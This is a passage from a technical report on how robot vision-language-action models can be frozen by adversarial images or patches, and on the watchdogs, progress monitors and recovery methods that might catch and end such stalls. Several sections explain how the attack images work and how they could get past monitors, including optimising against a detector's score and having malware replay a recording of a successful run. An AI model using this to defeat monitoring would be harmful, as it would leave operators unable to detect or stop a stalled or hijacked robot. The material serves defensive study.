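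The physical evidence for CertVLA is thin. A patch cut π₀.₅'s successes from 9 in 10 trials to 4, and the defence raised them to 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checks also take time. With an 8 by 8 grid of masks, one of the settings in the study, even the quickest possible approval takes more than 60 model runs. At OpenVLA's speed, that is about 11 seconds per decision if the runs happen one after another, so the defence could itself stall the robot.

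Simple filters are faster, but they have done little against patches. Han and colleagues, whose patches push robots towards taking no action, tried JPEG compression, coarser colours and random noise, and the attack remained effective at every filter strength they tested. Wang, Han and colleagues likewise found that JPEG compression and blurring gave little protection against their patches. *RECLAIM* (2026) proposes using the robot model's attention to guide the cleaning of the image, and points out that image recognition tests don't measure whether a cleaned picture keeps the details a robot needs for its next movement.

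A filter that coarsens an image's colours may not remove a faint pattern. Reducing each colour to eight levels puts the levels about 36 apart, so rounding usually erases a change of 4. In roughly one case in nine, however, the change pushes the value across a rounding boundary, and the value jumps by about 36 in the attacker's direction. In the crude weighted-sum model, these rare jumps add up to about the same total shift as the original small changes. Blurring could work better because it averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens a fine-grained pattern, but it also removes detail that the robot may need.

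A filter can also be used to compare the model's outputs with and without it. This method, called feature squeezing, doesn't need to locate the alteration, so it could also work for one that covers the whole image. In their comparison, Wang, Xu and Li measured how well it separated attacked frames from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For patches, it scored 0.90 to 0.93 on OpenVLA, but between 0.57 and nearly 1 on π₀, depending on the patch. The warning sign of a freeze would be a "do nothing" output for the camera's image but a movement command for a slightly filtered copy. OpenVLA sometimes nearly stands still without any attack, so some harmless images would probably trigger the same warning.

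## What timers and heartbeats catch and miss

If an altered image gets past the defences, the resulting stall may still show up in the timing of the robot's software. The usual check is a timer that raises an alarm when an expected signal doesn't arrive. It detects crashed or slow models well, but misses a model that outputs "do nothing" on time.

### A counter that software must keep resetting

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in hardware, that counts down from a set value. Working software keeps resetting it. If the software hangs, the counter reaches zero and the timer restarts the computer. Koopman (2014), in *Proper watchdog timer use*, adds that some systems should instead stay shut down if waiting for maintenance is better than trying again.

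Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* describes how a processor on the lunar probe Clementine hung in May 1994 and left one or more thrusters firing. The engineers had written a time limit for the thrusters, but it was part of the software that had hung, and the mission didn't use the processor's hardware watchdog. Controllers on Earth sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect, and by the time a hardware reset worked, the fuel was almost gone. Ganssle advises keeping the watchdog independent of the computer it supervises and making sure it can at least put the machine into a safe state.

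The safe state for a robot arm is usually stopped, although stopping can itself cause harm. An arm stopped by a watchdog is as still as a frozen one, but the watchdog can log an error and alert someone.

### Heartbeats, deadlines and command timeouts

A robot typically runs several programs, often on more than one computer, so the programs also need to monitor each other. A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. In ROS 2, a widely used set of software tools for robots, programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* include a deadline, which is the longest expected gap between messages on a topic, and "liveliness", which determines how a program shows that it is still running.

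Timers and heartbeats do little by default. Unless a developer chooses a duration, the software usually treats the time allowed as infinite. If a message misses its deadline, ROS 2 calls a function if the developer has supplied one, and that function has to stop the robot. Setting a deadline only at the receiving end is worse than setting none, because it blocks the messages entirely. For example, if the motor controller is set to expect a message every 250 ms and the sender has no deadline set, ROS 2 treats the two as incompatible and passes no messages between them.

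With the automatic form of liveliness, the message-passing layer renews the signal for as long as the process runs, so the signal reveals little about the model. *ROS QoS* (Burek, 2019) quotes the underlying standard, which recommends this setting for detecting the failure of a whole process but not a fault in the application's logic. With the manual setting, the program has to send a message on the topic or explicitly declare itself alive.

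A command timeout acts directly on the motors. ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller*, which drives wheeled bases, by default stops the base if no new speed command arrives for 0.5 seconds. Hello Robot's *Watchdog on joint velocity* uses a one-second limit. Before the company added it, a base under speed control would keep driving after someone ended the program steering it.

Arms often have much tighter limits. According to Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements*, a Franka arm should receive a command every millisecond. If a motion command is missing, the arm extrapolates from the previous ones, and it stops with an error after about 20 losses in a row.

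### Three cases at ten answers a second

The timeout has to be longer than the normal gap between signals, or small irregularities would trigger it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI agents that report their status to a server, proposes a timeout of 2.5 times the expected interval. If an agent is due to send a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the server marks it unreachable after 25 seconds of silence. That allows for one lost heartbeat plus some variation in network delay. The draft covers intervals of 1 to 300 seconds, which are too long for a fast robot loop, so only the multiplier can be used there.

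Suppose a robot's loop runs at 100 ms intervals, the model takes up nearly all of each pass, and each answer resets a timer with a 250 ms timeout. The last normal answer arrives at 1.00 seconds. The table shows what happens next in three cases, using calculated times.

| Time | Model crashes | Model becomes seven times slower | Model freezes the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Timer at 250 ms | Timer at 250 ms | Timer at 250 ms |
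| 1.10 s | No answer, 150 ms left | No answer, 150 ms left | "Do nothing", timer back to 250 ms |
| 1.20 s | No answer, 50 ms left | No answer, 50 ms left | "Do nothing", timer back to 250 ms |
| 1.25 s | **Alarm** | **Alarm** | 200 ms left |
| 1.70 s | Still no answer | Late answer arrives | Seventh "do nothing" since 1.00 s |

The timer catches the crash and the delay within a quarter of a second. In the third case, the model keeps returning "do nothing" on time, so the timer never falls below 150 ms. After an hour, the model has returned "do nothing" 36,000 times without triggering an alarm, although the task is not advancing.

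This timeout misses any slowdown of less than 2.5 times. Even the strongest sign in Han, Wu and Chen's road images slowed Kimi-VL by less than that on average. An attacker who kept the slowdown at 2.4 times could cut this robot from ten answers a second to about four without setting off the timer.

When the alarm goes off, a crash looks the same as a delay. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, ran into this problem while training a language model on a computing cluster. The failures they saw were indefinite waits, not crashes, and with short deadlines, slow but healthy machines were treated as dead. They gave each machine 600 seconds to start up, then checked it every 30 seconds with a deadline of 120 seconds. A robot needs far shorter times, but a separate startup allowance still makes sense because loading a large model takes much longer than running it once.

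The robot also needs a rule for handling the late answer at 1.70 seconds. In the draft by Gosmar and colleagues, any new message from an unreachable agent restores its normal status. If a robot's alarm worked like that, a model seven times slower than usual would repeatedly switch it on for 450 ms and off for 250 ms. That may be fine on a status display but is a poor way to control motors. Ganssle recalls a gauge that measured hot steel with a radioactive source. Its watchdog correctly closed the shutter after a crash, but the crashed code kept running and reopened it while someone had his head in the beam. For a robot, it is safer to discard the late answer and keep the alarm on until something has checked the system. The robot software in *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026) discards stale chunks of movements, then requests a new chunk or ends the run.

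### Timers for models that plan ahead

A model that groups actions into chunks produces output less often, so the same timeout no longer fits. In *vla.cpp* (2026), an arm carries out 25 movements at 20 per second, which takes 1.25 seconds, and then waits for the next chunk. The wait was between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds, depending on the computer running the model, so the normal gap between chunks ranged from about 1.4 to 4.9 seconds. A timeout of 2.5 intervals would be 3.4 seconds on the fastest computer and over 12 on the slowest. The 3.4-second timeout would raise an alarm in every cycle on the slowest computer.

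One solution is to send the time limit with the movements. In ROS's *reverse interface*, each message to a Universal Robots arm already includes how long the robot should wait for the next one. A message with a long chunk of movements could then allow a long wait.

Chunks can also hide a failure for a while. The arms in *When to Switch* (2026) pause only if the remaining movements run out before the model answers, and until then the motors receive commands at the usual rate. If a model crashed just after delivering a 1.25-second chunk, a 0.5-second command timeout would stop the robot 1.75 seconds after the crash. A timer on the model's answers could raise the alarm earlier only if its limit were shorter than 1.75 seconds.

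### Where the timer has to sit

In all of these cases, something the model produces resets the timer, but it is easy to build a robot in which something else resets it. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes how this can happen with a library for controlling drones. The library sends heartbeats once a second for as long as it is loaded, even if the application using it has hung, so the drone receives the same heartbeats from a working application and a stuck one. MAVSDK therefore offers a watchdog that stops the heartbeats unless the application keeps renewing them, but it is off by default. The documentation also warns against renewing them from a separate timer thread, because that thread could keep running while the rest of the application was stuck.

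If a thread like that reset the timer in the example above every 100 ms, all three columns would look like the last one. The timer would never run out, even if the model crashed at 1.01 seconds.

Koopman's rule for a computer with several tasks is that every task must report before the watchdog is reset. On a robot, the camera software, the model and the motor controller could each set a flag after finishing a pass. A small program would reset the watchdog only when all three flags were set, then clear them. This would also catch a dead camera whose last picture the model keeps processing, if the camera software sets its flag only for a new picture.

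A controller that repeats old commands causes the same problem between the model and the arm. A Franka arm needs a thousand commands a second and the model in the example gives ten answers, so another program has to supply about 99 of every 100 commands, perhaps by planning a smooth path to the latest target. If the model crashes, this program may keep sending the last target indefinitely. The arm then gets a valid command every millisecond, so it never reaches its limit of 20 losses. Franka's own gap-filling is less of a problem because it lasts only about 20 ms.

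To catch repeated commands based on an old picture, every command can carry the time its picture was taken, and the controller can refuse the command if the picture is too old. ROS 2 can drop old messages, but it measures their age from when a program published them, so a repeated command would count as new each time.

A timer's placement affects whether it can catch a freeze. A timer on the model's answers misses an empty chunk from SpatialVLA because it checks only whether an answer arrives. A command timeout at the motors would run out and report an error if the software sends no command for an empty chunk, but not if the software tells the arm to hold its position. An OpenVLA freeze would not trigger this timeout either, since the model keeps producing valid commands for almost no movement.

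### What a restart can fix

A restart clears faults inside the software, such as a crashed process or two programs that are each waiting for the other, but it doesn't change what is in front of the camera. If a sign there has slowed the model, it will slow the restarted model too, and the timer will run out again. Faulty hardware can cause the same endless cycle, so designers often limit the number of automatic restarts.

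The timer doesn't trigger a restart during a freeze, but a person might. A restart should make no difference to OpenVLA as long as the picture stays the same, because the model keeps no record of earlier passes. In Han and colleagues' physical test, removing the printed patch changed the scene and ended the freeze.

A restart can still help by accident. Many arms return to a standard position when they start, which changes the view of a camera mounted on the arm. A faint pattern made for one view might then stop working, though a patch designed for many views might still work. Restarting could also stop malware that was altering the camera's images, unless the malware restarts with the computer.

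Koopman and Ganssle both want engineers to treat each watchdog reset as evidence of a fault and investigate it. For a camera-driven robot, the last few images and the model's outputs are probably the most useful data to save. Without them, an attack that ended with the restart would be hard to tell from an ordinary software fault.

### Resetting the timer only for work done

Ganssle recommends resetting a watchdog only after the code "has done several unrelated good things". Gosmar and colleagues propose something similar in their draft, where each heartbeat should come from the agent's main work loop and carry a counter that goes up when the agent completes a step. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter doesn't rise for a set time, the server marks the agent as stalled, even though its heartbeats are still arriving.

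This would catch a blocked main loop, but whether it would catch a freeze depends on what counts as a step. The draft lists a model call, a tool call and a message sent as examples of steps. A frozen robot still completes a model call on every pass, so its counter would rise ten times a second. To detect a freeze, the counter would have to depend on something that a stream of "do nothing" answers can't produce, such as the hand getting closer to the carrot.

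Koopman made the same distinction when a reader asked about a slow mechanical clock run by a fast processor. The watchdog should confirm that the main loop is running, so that the clock can move to its next state when the time comes. Checking that the clock does move from time to time is a separate job, and the method depends on the application.

The two checks also need different time limits. Koopman notes that an 800 ms timer on a task due every 5 ms gives no warning until the task is 795 ms late. With only a ten-second timer for progress, a robot's crash could go unnoticed that long. With only a timer requiring progress within 250 ms, the robot would stop whenever the arm paused to let the gripper close. With both, the short timer catches the crash and the delay at 1.25 seconds, and the long one catches the freeze at 11 seconds, after a hundred "do nothing" answers. The long timer must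 also allow for intended waiting. Gosmar and colleagues exempt tasks waiting for a person's approval or for more input, and a robot holding a cup under a tap would need a similar exemption.

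## Monitors that check whether the task advances

A timer that allows ten seconds for progress needs a way to measure progress. The simplest measure is the arm's movement, which the joint sensors record without the camera.

### Has the arm moved?

Write *x*(*t*) for the position of the hand at time *t*, calculated from the joint angles. A simple monitor raises an alarm if an instruction has been open for the last *W* seconds and

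$$\max_{t-W\le s\le t}\|x(s)-x(t-W)\|<d,$$

which means that the hand has stayed within a distance *d* of where it was *W* seconds ago. An arm on standby has no open instruction, so it can stand still all night without an alarm.

If *d* is 1 cm and *W* is 5 seconds, a freeze that stops the arm 12 seconds into a task triggers the alarm at about 17 seconds. But the arm also pauses for good reasons. On a normal day it might pause 500 times during open tasks: 400 times for 1 second while the gripper closes, 80 times for 4 seconds while an object settles, 15 times for 12 seconds while someone reaches across the table, and 5 times for 40 seconds while a cup fills. With these invented figures, the choice of window has the following effect.

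| Window | False alarms per day | Delay in reporting a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 100 | 2 s |
| 5 s | 20 | 5 s |
| 15 s | 5 | 15 s |
| 60 s | 0 | 60 s |

If a real freeze happened once a month, the 5-second window would produce about 600 false alarms for each true one. Exempting planned waits, such as the one for the cup to fill, would remove only a quarter of the false alarms. The rest come from people's arms, which the software can't plan for.

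A longer window also gives a stalled arm more time to drift. At the 0.75 mm a second from the earlier rounding example, the hand would move 1 cm in just over 13 seconds, so a monitor with a 15-second window would never report the stall. Some stalls involve much more movement. In Cowling's stalled episodes, SmolVLA typically wandered by 7 degrees, which would move the hand 6 cm if the joint were half a metre away. Raising *d* enough to catch these stalls would make slow, careful work look like a stall.

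### Has the task moved?

An arm can also keep moving without advancing its task, and the movement rule would raise no alarm. *SAFE* (2025) mentions robots that repeatedly try to grasp an object and miss until time runs out. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot that should have opened the middle drawer of a cabinet but opened the top one and put a bowl inside, which was a different task.

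A better rule follows the state of the task. For the carrot, the states might be "hand at the carrot", "carrot in the gripper" and "carrot lifted". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, treat an agent as stalled at step *t* if its progress state *s* has not changed for δ steps:

$$s_{t-\delta+1}=\dots=s_t.$$

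They set δ to 10 for simulated agents that carry objects around a house. When the alarm went off, the software returned to the last milestone and tried a different style of planning. This raised the success rate to 47%, from 31% for an agent that never switched. The figures measure detection and switching together, so they don't show how often the alarm was right.

Ten passes of OpenVLA take less than two seconds, which is too short for a robot arm to reach the carrot even when it is moving normally. A monitor for the arm therefore needs either a longer limit or finer states, such as the remaining distance to the carrot. It can read the state directly in a simulator, but on a real table it needs sensors. For example, a gripper that stops before it has fully closed is probably holding something.

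The simplest rule limits the total time an attempt can take. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tested an alarm that goes off once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The alarm went off 49 to 158 steps after the attempt had gone wrong, compared with 10 to 28 steps for the paper's own detector. At OpenVLA's speed, the alarm's delay would be 8 to 26 seconds. This is slow, but a manipulated image can't fool the rule because it doesn't use images.

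### Comparing successive plans

Most learned monitors try to detect failure earlier. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) describe one called Sentinel in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. They built it for diffusion policies, which generate action chunks from random noise. It has two parts because they expected robots running these policies either to behave erratically or to do something useless very consistently.

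The part for erratic behaviour, STAC, compares successive chunks. Suppose each chunk contains 16 movements and the robot carries out 8 before the model predicts again. The last 8 movements of the old chunk then cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one, and a model that is coping well should plan roughly the same thing both times. Chunks vary at random, so the software draws a batch at each prediction and measures the statistical distance *D* between the two batches over the shared moments. It adds up these distances during the run:

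$$\eta_j=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}D(\text{batch}_i,\text{batch}_{i+1}).$$

The alarm goes off when η exceeds a threshold, which Agia and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of the final scores from successful runs. They used 50 such runs for each simulated task and 10 for the physical one.

A frozen arm passes this test because the old and new chunks both amount to "stay", so *D* is close to zero and the score hardly rises. Agia and colleagues give a robot that stalls on constant outputs as an example of what STAC can't detect.

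The other part is a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, that judges progress. It receives a description of the task, a video of the run so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and has to reason about them before answering "ok" or "failure". When GPT-4o received a single image instead of the video, it classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which would be too slow to prevent a collision but is acceptable for an arm that is standing still.

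In simulated tests where most failures were of the consistent kind, STAC alone caught 44% of them. The two parts together caught 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. On a physical robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successes. Ten failures are too few to establish a high detection rate, since a monitor that catches 75% of failures would catch all 10 about 6% of the time.

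Sentinel needs no examples of failures, an advantage that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also emphasises. That helps with freezing attacks, because a robot's owner is unlikely to have recordings of any. But STAC doesn't work with OpenVLA, which predicts one movement at a time, so successive predictions never overlap. Drawing extra chunks also takes time. *SAFE* reports that drawing ten at once made π₀ 1.5 times slower and π₀-fast 2.2 times slower.

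### Reading the model's internal state

The detector in *SAFE* uses the numbers in the VLA model's last layer, just before the model turns them into an output. At each step, a small network *g* converts these numbers, written *e*, into a single value. A function σ squeezes that value to between 0 and 1, and the software adds up the results:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

Training raises this score on failed runs and lowers it on successful ones, using only a label for whether each run failed. At each moment in a run, the alarm threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin. The developer sets the margin so that no more than a chosen share of successful runs, such as 15%, should ever trigger an alarm. This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen share in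 three of the five test settings.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The physical tests used 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each, and three of the tasks were new to the detector.

| Model and setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 |
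| π₀-fast, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π₀, SimplerEnv (another simulator) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π₀-fast, physical Franka arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. To prevent this, the tests compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one. On LIBERO, the detector also flagged 40% of π₀-fast's failures after the first step, before anything could have gone wrong. It was presumably responding to a difficult starting scene, which is useful but different from detecting a stall.

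*SAFE* contains evidence about ordinary freezes. In most of OpenVLA's failed runs on LIBERO, the arm froze or shook around one position, so the detector had many stalls to learn from. In one example on a physical robot, the detector raised the alarm after the arm had frozen. People found freezes hard to label because a frozen arm sometimes recovers by itself, so they generally marked a failure only after the arm had been stuck for a few seconds.

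Ahmed and colleagues use internal numbers too, but first break them down into parts that people can interpret. Their detector, MIND, passes numbers from the model's middle layers through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each set of numbers as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. An entry gets a name, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", if the named fact is true at least 90% of the time when the entry is active.

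For each named entry, MIND records whether it is active now, how often it has been active over a short, a medium and a long window, and how often it has switched on or off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these numbers. MIND raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row. The threshold allows a small fixed share of false alarms on successful runs.

On π₀.₅ in simulation, MIND caught 99% of failures with false alarms on 3% of successful runs. A detector that used all the internal numbers directly caught 95%, with false alarms on 6%. On a physical arm, neither detector was clearly better than chance. The operator had stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so the recordings showed little of each failure.

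Both detectors may have trouble with an arm that freezes before it starts, which is also when a single-view attack is easiest. The main version of SAFE scores each frame separately, so a resting pose that is common at the start of successful runs adds little to the score, however long the arm stays in it. Another version uses a network that carries memory from frame to frame and could in principle learn to recognise a long wait. MIND keeps a history, but if the same entries are active in every frame, its averages soon stop changing and look much like those of an arm that has just received its instruction.

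### Estimating how close the task is to completion

The monitor in *Back on Track* estimates how soon the robot's current model is likely to finish the task. Its inputs are the joint readings and a description of the camera image from SigLIP2, a general-purpose image encoder. It learns a "liveness value" *V* from recorded runs, using the rule

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s),V(s')\}.$$

Here *s* is the current state and *s′* the next one, γ is a number slightly below 1, and ℓ is −1 in the final state of a successful run and +1 everywhere else. The rule passes the −1 at the end of a successful run backwards, weakening it a little at each step. For a state from which the robot always finishes in *n* more steps, it gives

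$$V=1-2\gamma^{\,n+1},$$

and for a state from which it never finishes, it gives *V* = 1. If γ were 0.99, *V* would be about −0.62 with 20 steps to go, zero with 68 and +0.28 with 100. If the robot sometimes fails from a state, *V* lies between these figures and 1.

Crosby and colleagues average the estimates of five networks and smooth the result over three frames. An arm at the start of a task has a high *V* even when nothing is wrong, so the threshold begins near +1 and falls to almost zero by frame 120, about six seconds in. An arm that is still in its starting position by then should trigger the alarm. The falling threshold is much better suited to detecting a freeze at the start than a fixed one would be.

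They tested the method on ten simulated tasks with π₀.₅, which normally completes 98% of them. To get enough failures, they shifted the arm and the objects at the start, which lowered success to 72.6%. They ran each of 3,000 trials with and without the monitor, using the same starting conditions and random seed. The alarm went off in 94% of the trials that the robot would otherwise have failed and 16% of those it would have completed. By these figures, about 770 of the roughly 1,120 trials with an alarm would have failed without the monitor.

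After an alarm, the software gets one chunk from the robot's model and generates many variations on it. A small "world model" predicts where each variation would lead. The robot carries out the first few movements of the variation with the lowest predicted *V*, then returns control to the original model. This rescued 369 trials but spoiled 102 that would have succeeded, raising overall success to 81.5%. The gain was largest in the drawer task, where success rose from 66.7% to 93.7%. In a task with a wine bottle, success fell slightly because the world model predicted grasps that didn't happen and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over.

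A physical Franka arm's success rate at opening a lunchbox rose from 40% (120 trials) to 60% (50 trials). The alarm went off at least once in each of the 20 trials that still failed, so the remaining problem was correction, not detection. Each round of planning took 108 milliseconds, less time than one query to the robot's own model.

A freeze late in the task could be harder to catch. Suppose an attack stops the arm 20 steps before it would have finished. The joints and the scene look the same as in a successful run, so *V* stays around −0.62, far below the threshold, while the arm is stopped. The estimate is valid only if the model keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs, and under attack it doesn't. Applying the window rule to *V* would fix this by flagging a problem whenever *V* hasn't fallen by a set amount in ten seconds, even if *V* is low.

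The correction might not help much against an attack either. It starts from the chunk that the model returns, which in a freeze means "do nothing". It leaves the gripper command unchanged, so it could move the hand to the carrot but not close the gripper around it. If SpatialVLA returned an empty chunk, the correction would have nothing to vary.

A liveness monitor also depends on the goal it is given. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar value to predict whether a humanoid robot can avoid a fall. The goal is for the robot to stand upright and still, so a robot frozen in that position would get a perfect score. But the monitor also treats unfamiliar states as failures, and a similar check on images might flag some altered ones.

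### Can the same image fool the monitor?

Wang and colleagues claim, without testing it, that monitors can mistake a frozen robot for an idle or finished one. They cite *SAFE* and AdvQDet in support, but the detector in *SAFE* did flag an ordinary freeze. AdvQDet detects attackers who query a model repeatedly, which an attacker with a copy of the model does not need to do.

Their argument applies to STAC and to any monitor that treats stillness as a sign of success, but not to the movement rule, which raises an alarm when the arm is still and an instruction is open. A FreezeVLA image can't change either input.

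The question is harder for SAFE and MIND because they use numbers that the altered image has already influenced. This influence could even help SAFE. OpenVLA computes its action tokens directly from the last layer, so an image that forces "do nothing" must also change that layer. If the changed layer resembles the one in ordinary freezes, the detector may recognise it. This seems less likely for SpatialVLA, since normal training runs would rarely contain an end marker at the very start of an answer. An attacker who has the detector's parameters can also add its score to the optimisation and search for an image that freezes the arm while keeping the score low.

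Sentinel's vision-language model and the monitor by Crosby and colleagues use their own encoders, so FreezeVLA's pattern, which targets a different network, may not disturb them much. But the encoders aren't completely separate, because OpenVLA's includes SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, and patches made on one model sometimes work on related ones. Malware that controls the camera's images could also show both monitors a recording of a successful run. The joint readings would then not match the images, which is one reason to give a monitor both.

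A second monitor helps most when it catches stalls that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of stalls and their misses are independent, only 1% of stalls get past both. If the same altered image fools both, 10% could still get through. Their false alarms add up either way, as Agia and colleagues warn, so a second monitor with the same weakness as the first adds interruptions but little protection.

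A second camera in another position gives more independence, because a pattern made for one view wouldn't line up in the other. However, a printed patch might still be visible to both cameras, and malware might reach both video streams. Joint sensors avoid the problem of altered images, but they can't show whether the carrot is in the right place.

The robot needs a completion check that doesn't depend on the model's output. A scale under the basket or a second camera pointed at it could confirm that the carrot has arrived. The progress timer would keep running until the check succeeded, so an arm that had merely stopped moving would no longer count as finished.

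## Ending the stall and resuming the task

When a monitor reports a stall, the simplest response is to query the model again. Given the same image and instruction, a model like OpenVLA will probably return the same "do nothing" output. A model that starts from random noise might return a different one, but retrying rarely gets a stalled robot to make progress, even when nobody is attacking it. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restarted two robot models from 500 stalled states in simulated kitchens, six times each. With the instruction unchanged, 97% of these continuations made no further progress within 320 steps.

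To end a stall, something therefore has to change: the instruction, the camera's view, the arm's position, the controller or the person in charge.

### Changing the instruction

The models in *CoachSI* could usually carry out single steps, such as opening a cabinet, but stalled on tasks that combined several. Tao and colleagues replaced the whole-task instruction with one for the next unfinished step, such as turning on a particular burner. The models then completed that step 4.6 times as often, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. These figures imply a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so most stalls continued even with the correct instruction.

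A new instruction that only reworded the original task made almost no difference, and one that named the wrong step made the robot less likely to finish than leaving the instruction unchanged. Choosing the right step didn't require special access to the simulator. A general vision-language model achieved 91% of the gain by picking from a list of steps based on the camera images.

Such a coach should probably run only after an alarm. When Tao and colleagues left it on throughout, overall success fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. The coach prevented failure in 28.7% of the runs that would have failed without it, so by these figures it must have caused failure in about 43% of those that would have succeeded.

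In *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the software intervenes only after a monitor reports a risk four times in a row. It then discards the remaining movements and adds a recovery instruction to the original one. Once the recovery movements are finished, it goes back to the original instruction alone. In simulation, this raised π₀.₅'s success rate on LIBERO from 70.9% to 80.2%. On a physical robot with displaced objects, the success rate rose from 82.5% to 88.3%.

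Neither study included an attack, and a freezing attack is a different problem from an ordinary stall. In an ordinary stall, the model may need only a clearer instruction. Wang and colleagues designed their images to work against any instruction, so a next-step instruction would also have to overcome them. Some of the images failed on SpatialVLA, so a new instruction might occasionally work. It is worth trying once because it takes little time, but there is no reason to keep rephrasing it.

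### Changing the view

Moving the camera attacks the problem more directly, because FreezeVLA makes its pattern for a single view. Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ForkCast*, describe a system that can do this without waiting for an alarm. Each time the robot's model has produced a chunk of movements, ForkCast compares three options:

- carry out the chunk as planned
- move the camera to see the target object better, then ask the model for a new chunk
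- locate the object with separate vision software, and have a conventional motion planner move the gripper there and close it

For each option, a world model predicts the scene 64 control steps later. A small network converts each prediction into a progress score, and the robot carries out the option with the highest score. Continuing as planned is scored alongside the repairs every time, so there is no failure threshold to set.

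Wen and colleagues tested ForkCast on five simulated tasks in which a pillar hid the object or the object slipped 4 cm. The success rate was 13.3% for π₀.₅ alone and 30.0% with ForkCast, with 60 runs for each. Always using the better of the two repairs gave 21.7%. A version given the true outcome of each option before choosing reached 31.7%, so the main limit was the repairs themselves. On a physical robot with two arms, ForkCast improved success in all four settings tested.

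A frozen arm should do badly in this comparison, since no progress is predicted for a chunk that keeps the arm still. But ForkCast measures progress mostly by the object's distance from its goal, so the options can score the same until the object moves. In 14 of 30 recorded choices, every option made the same progress. ForkCast also picks the view that best centres the object, which could be the view the attacker designed the pattern for. A recovery system aimed at attacks would need to use a different view.

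The movement planner is also useful because it can reach for the carrot without the frozen model. It still relies on camera images, but it interprets them with different networks. After the reach, though, control returns to the model, which may freeze again.

These checks take time, but the delay matters little when the arm is already stalled. Scoring the options took 1.4 seconds, not counting the time to generate them, and raising the camera by 10 cm took about 5 seconds.

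Whether a new view ends the freeze depends on how the attacker delivers the image. A new view may be enough against a faint pattern, but with a printed patch, the camera may have to move until the patch is out of view. If malware keeps sending one stored picture, moving the camera won't end the freeze, but it will expose the problem because the picture won't change. In a related check, *ActFovea* (2026) compares movement in the picture, and how recent the picture is, with the robot's own movements. It raised success by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late.

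### Moving the arm back

An arm can also return to an earlier position and try again from there. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, add a small network that reads the robot model's internal numbers and estimates the probability that the run will fail. When the estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.90 to 0.99, depending on the model, the software pauses the model and plays the arm's recent movements in reverse. The unchanged model then resumes control. The software allows at most three retreats per run and ignores high estimates for 50 steps after each one.

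The software records how far the arm actually moved, rather than the distance commanded, so that after a command to push through a table, the arm doesn't retreat from a place it never reached. The simulation results on LIBERO-Long follow.

| Model | Success without retreats | Success with retreats | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π₀.₅ | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
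| π₀-fast | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Extra time doesn't explain these gains, because the models without retreats had just as many steps. Doubling the usual time limit raised their success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

On easier tasks, an unnecessary retreat can cost more than recovery gains. If a model succeeds in a share *S* of runs and fails in a share *F*, and the retreats rescue a fraction *c* of the failures but spoil a fraction *b* of the successes, then success changes by

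$$cF-bS.$$

π₀.₅ succeeded in 99.2% of runs on LIBERO-Object. Rescuing every failure there would add 0.8 points, while spoiling just 1% of the successes would take away nearly 1 point.

Backtrack would need changes to work on a frozen arm. At 20 steps a second, a retreat of 50 steps covers 2.5 seconds. If the arm has stood still for ten seconds, those 50 steps contain almost no movement, so playing them in reverse barely moves it. The software should skip the still period and retrace a set distance, such as the last 10 cm, instead of a set number of steps. It should also use joint readings to trigger its alarm, because an altered image may have changed the internal numbers that Landeg and Tambe use.

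Retreating is riskier if the arm is holding something. On LIBERO, Backtrack replays the gripper's commands too, so a retreat past the moment of grasping opens the gripper. That makes sense after a missed grasp, but it would drop a mug the arm was holding properly.

A retreat also gives the model a new view, but only if the camera is mounted on the arm. With a fixed camera, only the arm's position changes in the image, so most of an attacker's pattern would still match the scene.

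### How much does a delay cost?

Even if the altered image disappears, the robot may be unable to finish its task. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this for patches that cause wrong movements. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with EDPA patches covering 5% of each camera's picture. They removed the patch at chosen moments after it began to affect the robot's movements, then let the same model continue for the remaining time. Each chunk of movements lasts 0.4 seconds, so five chunks take two seconds.

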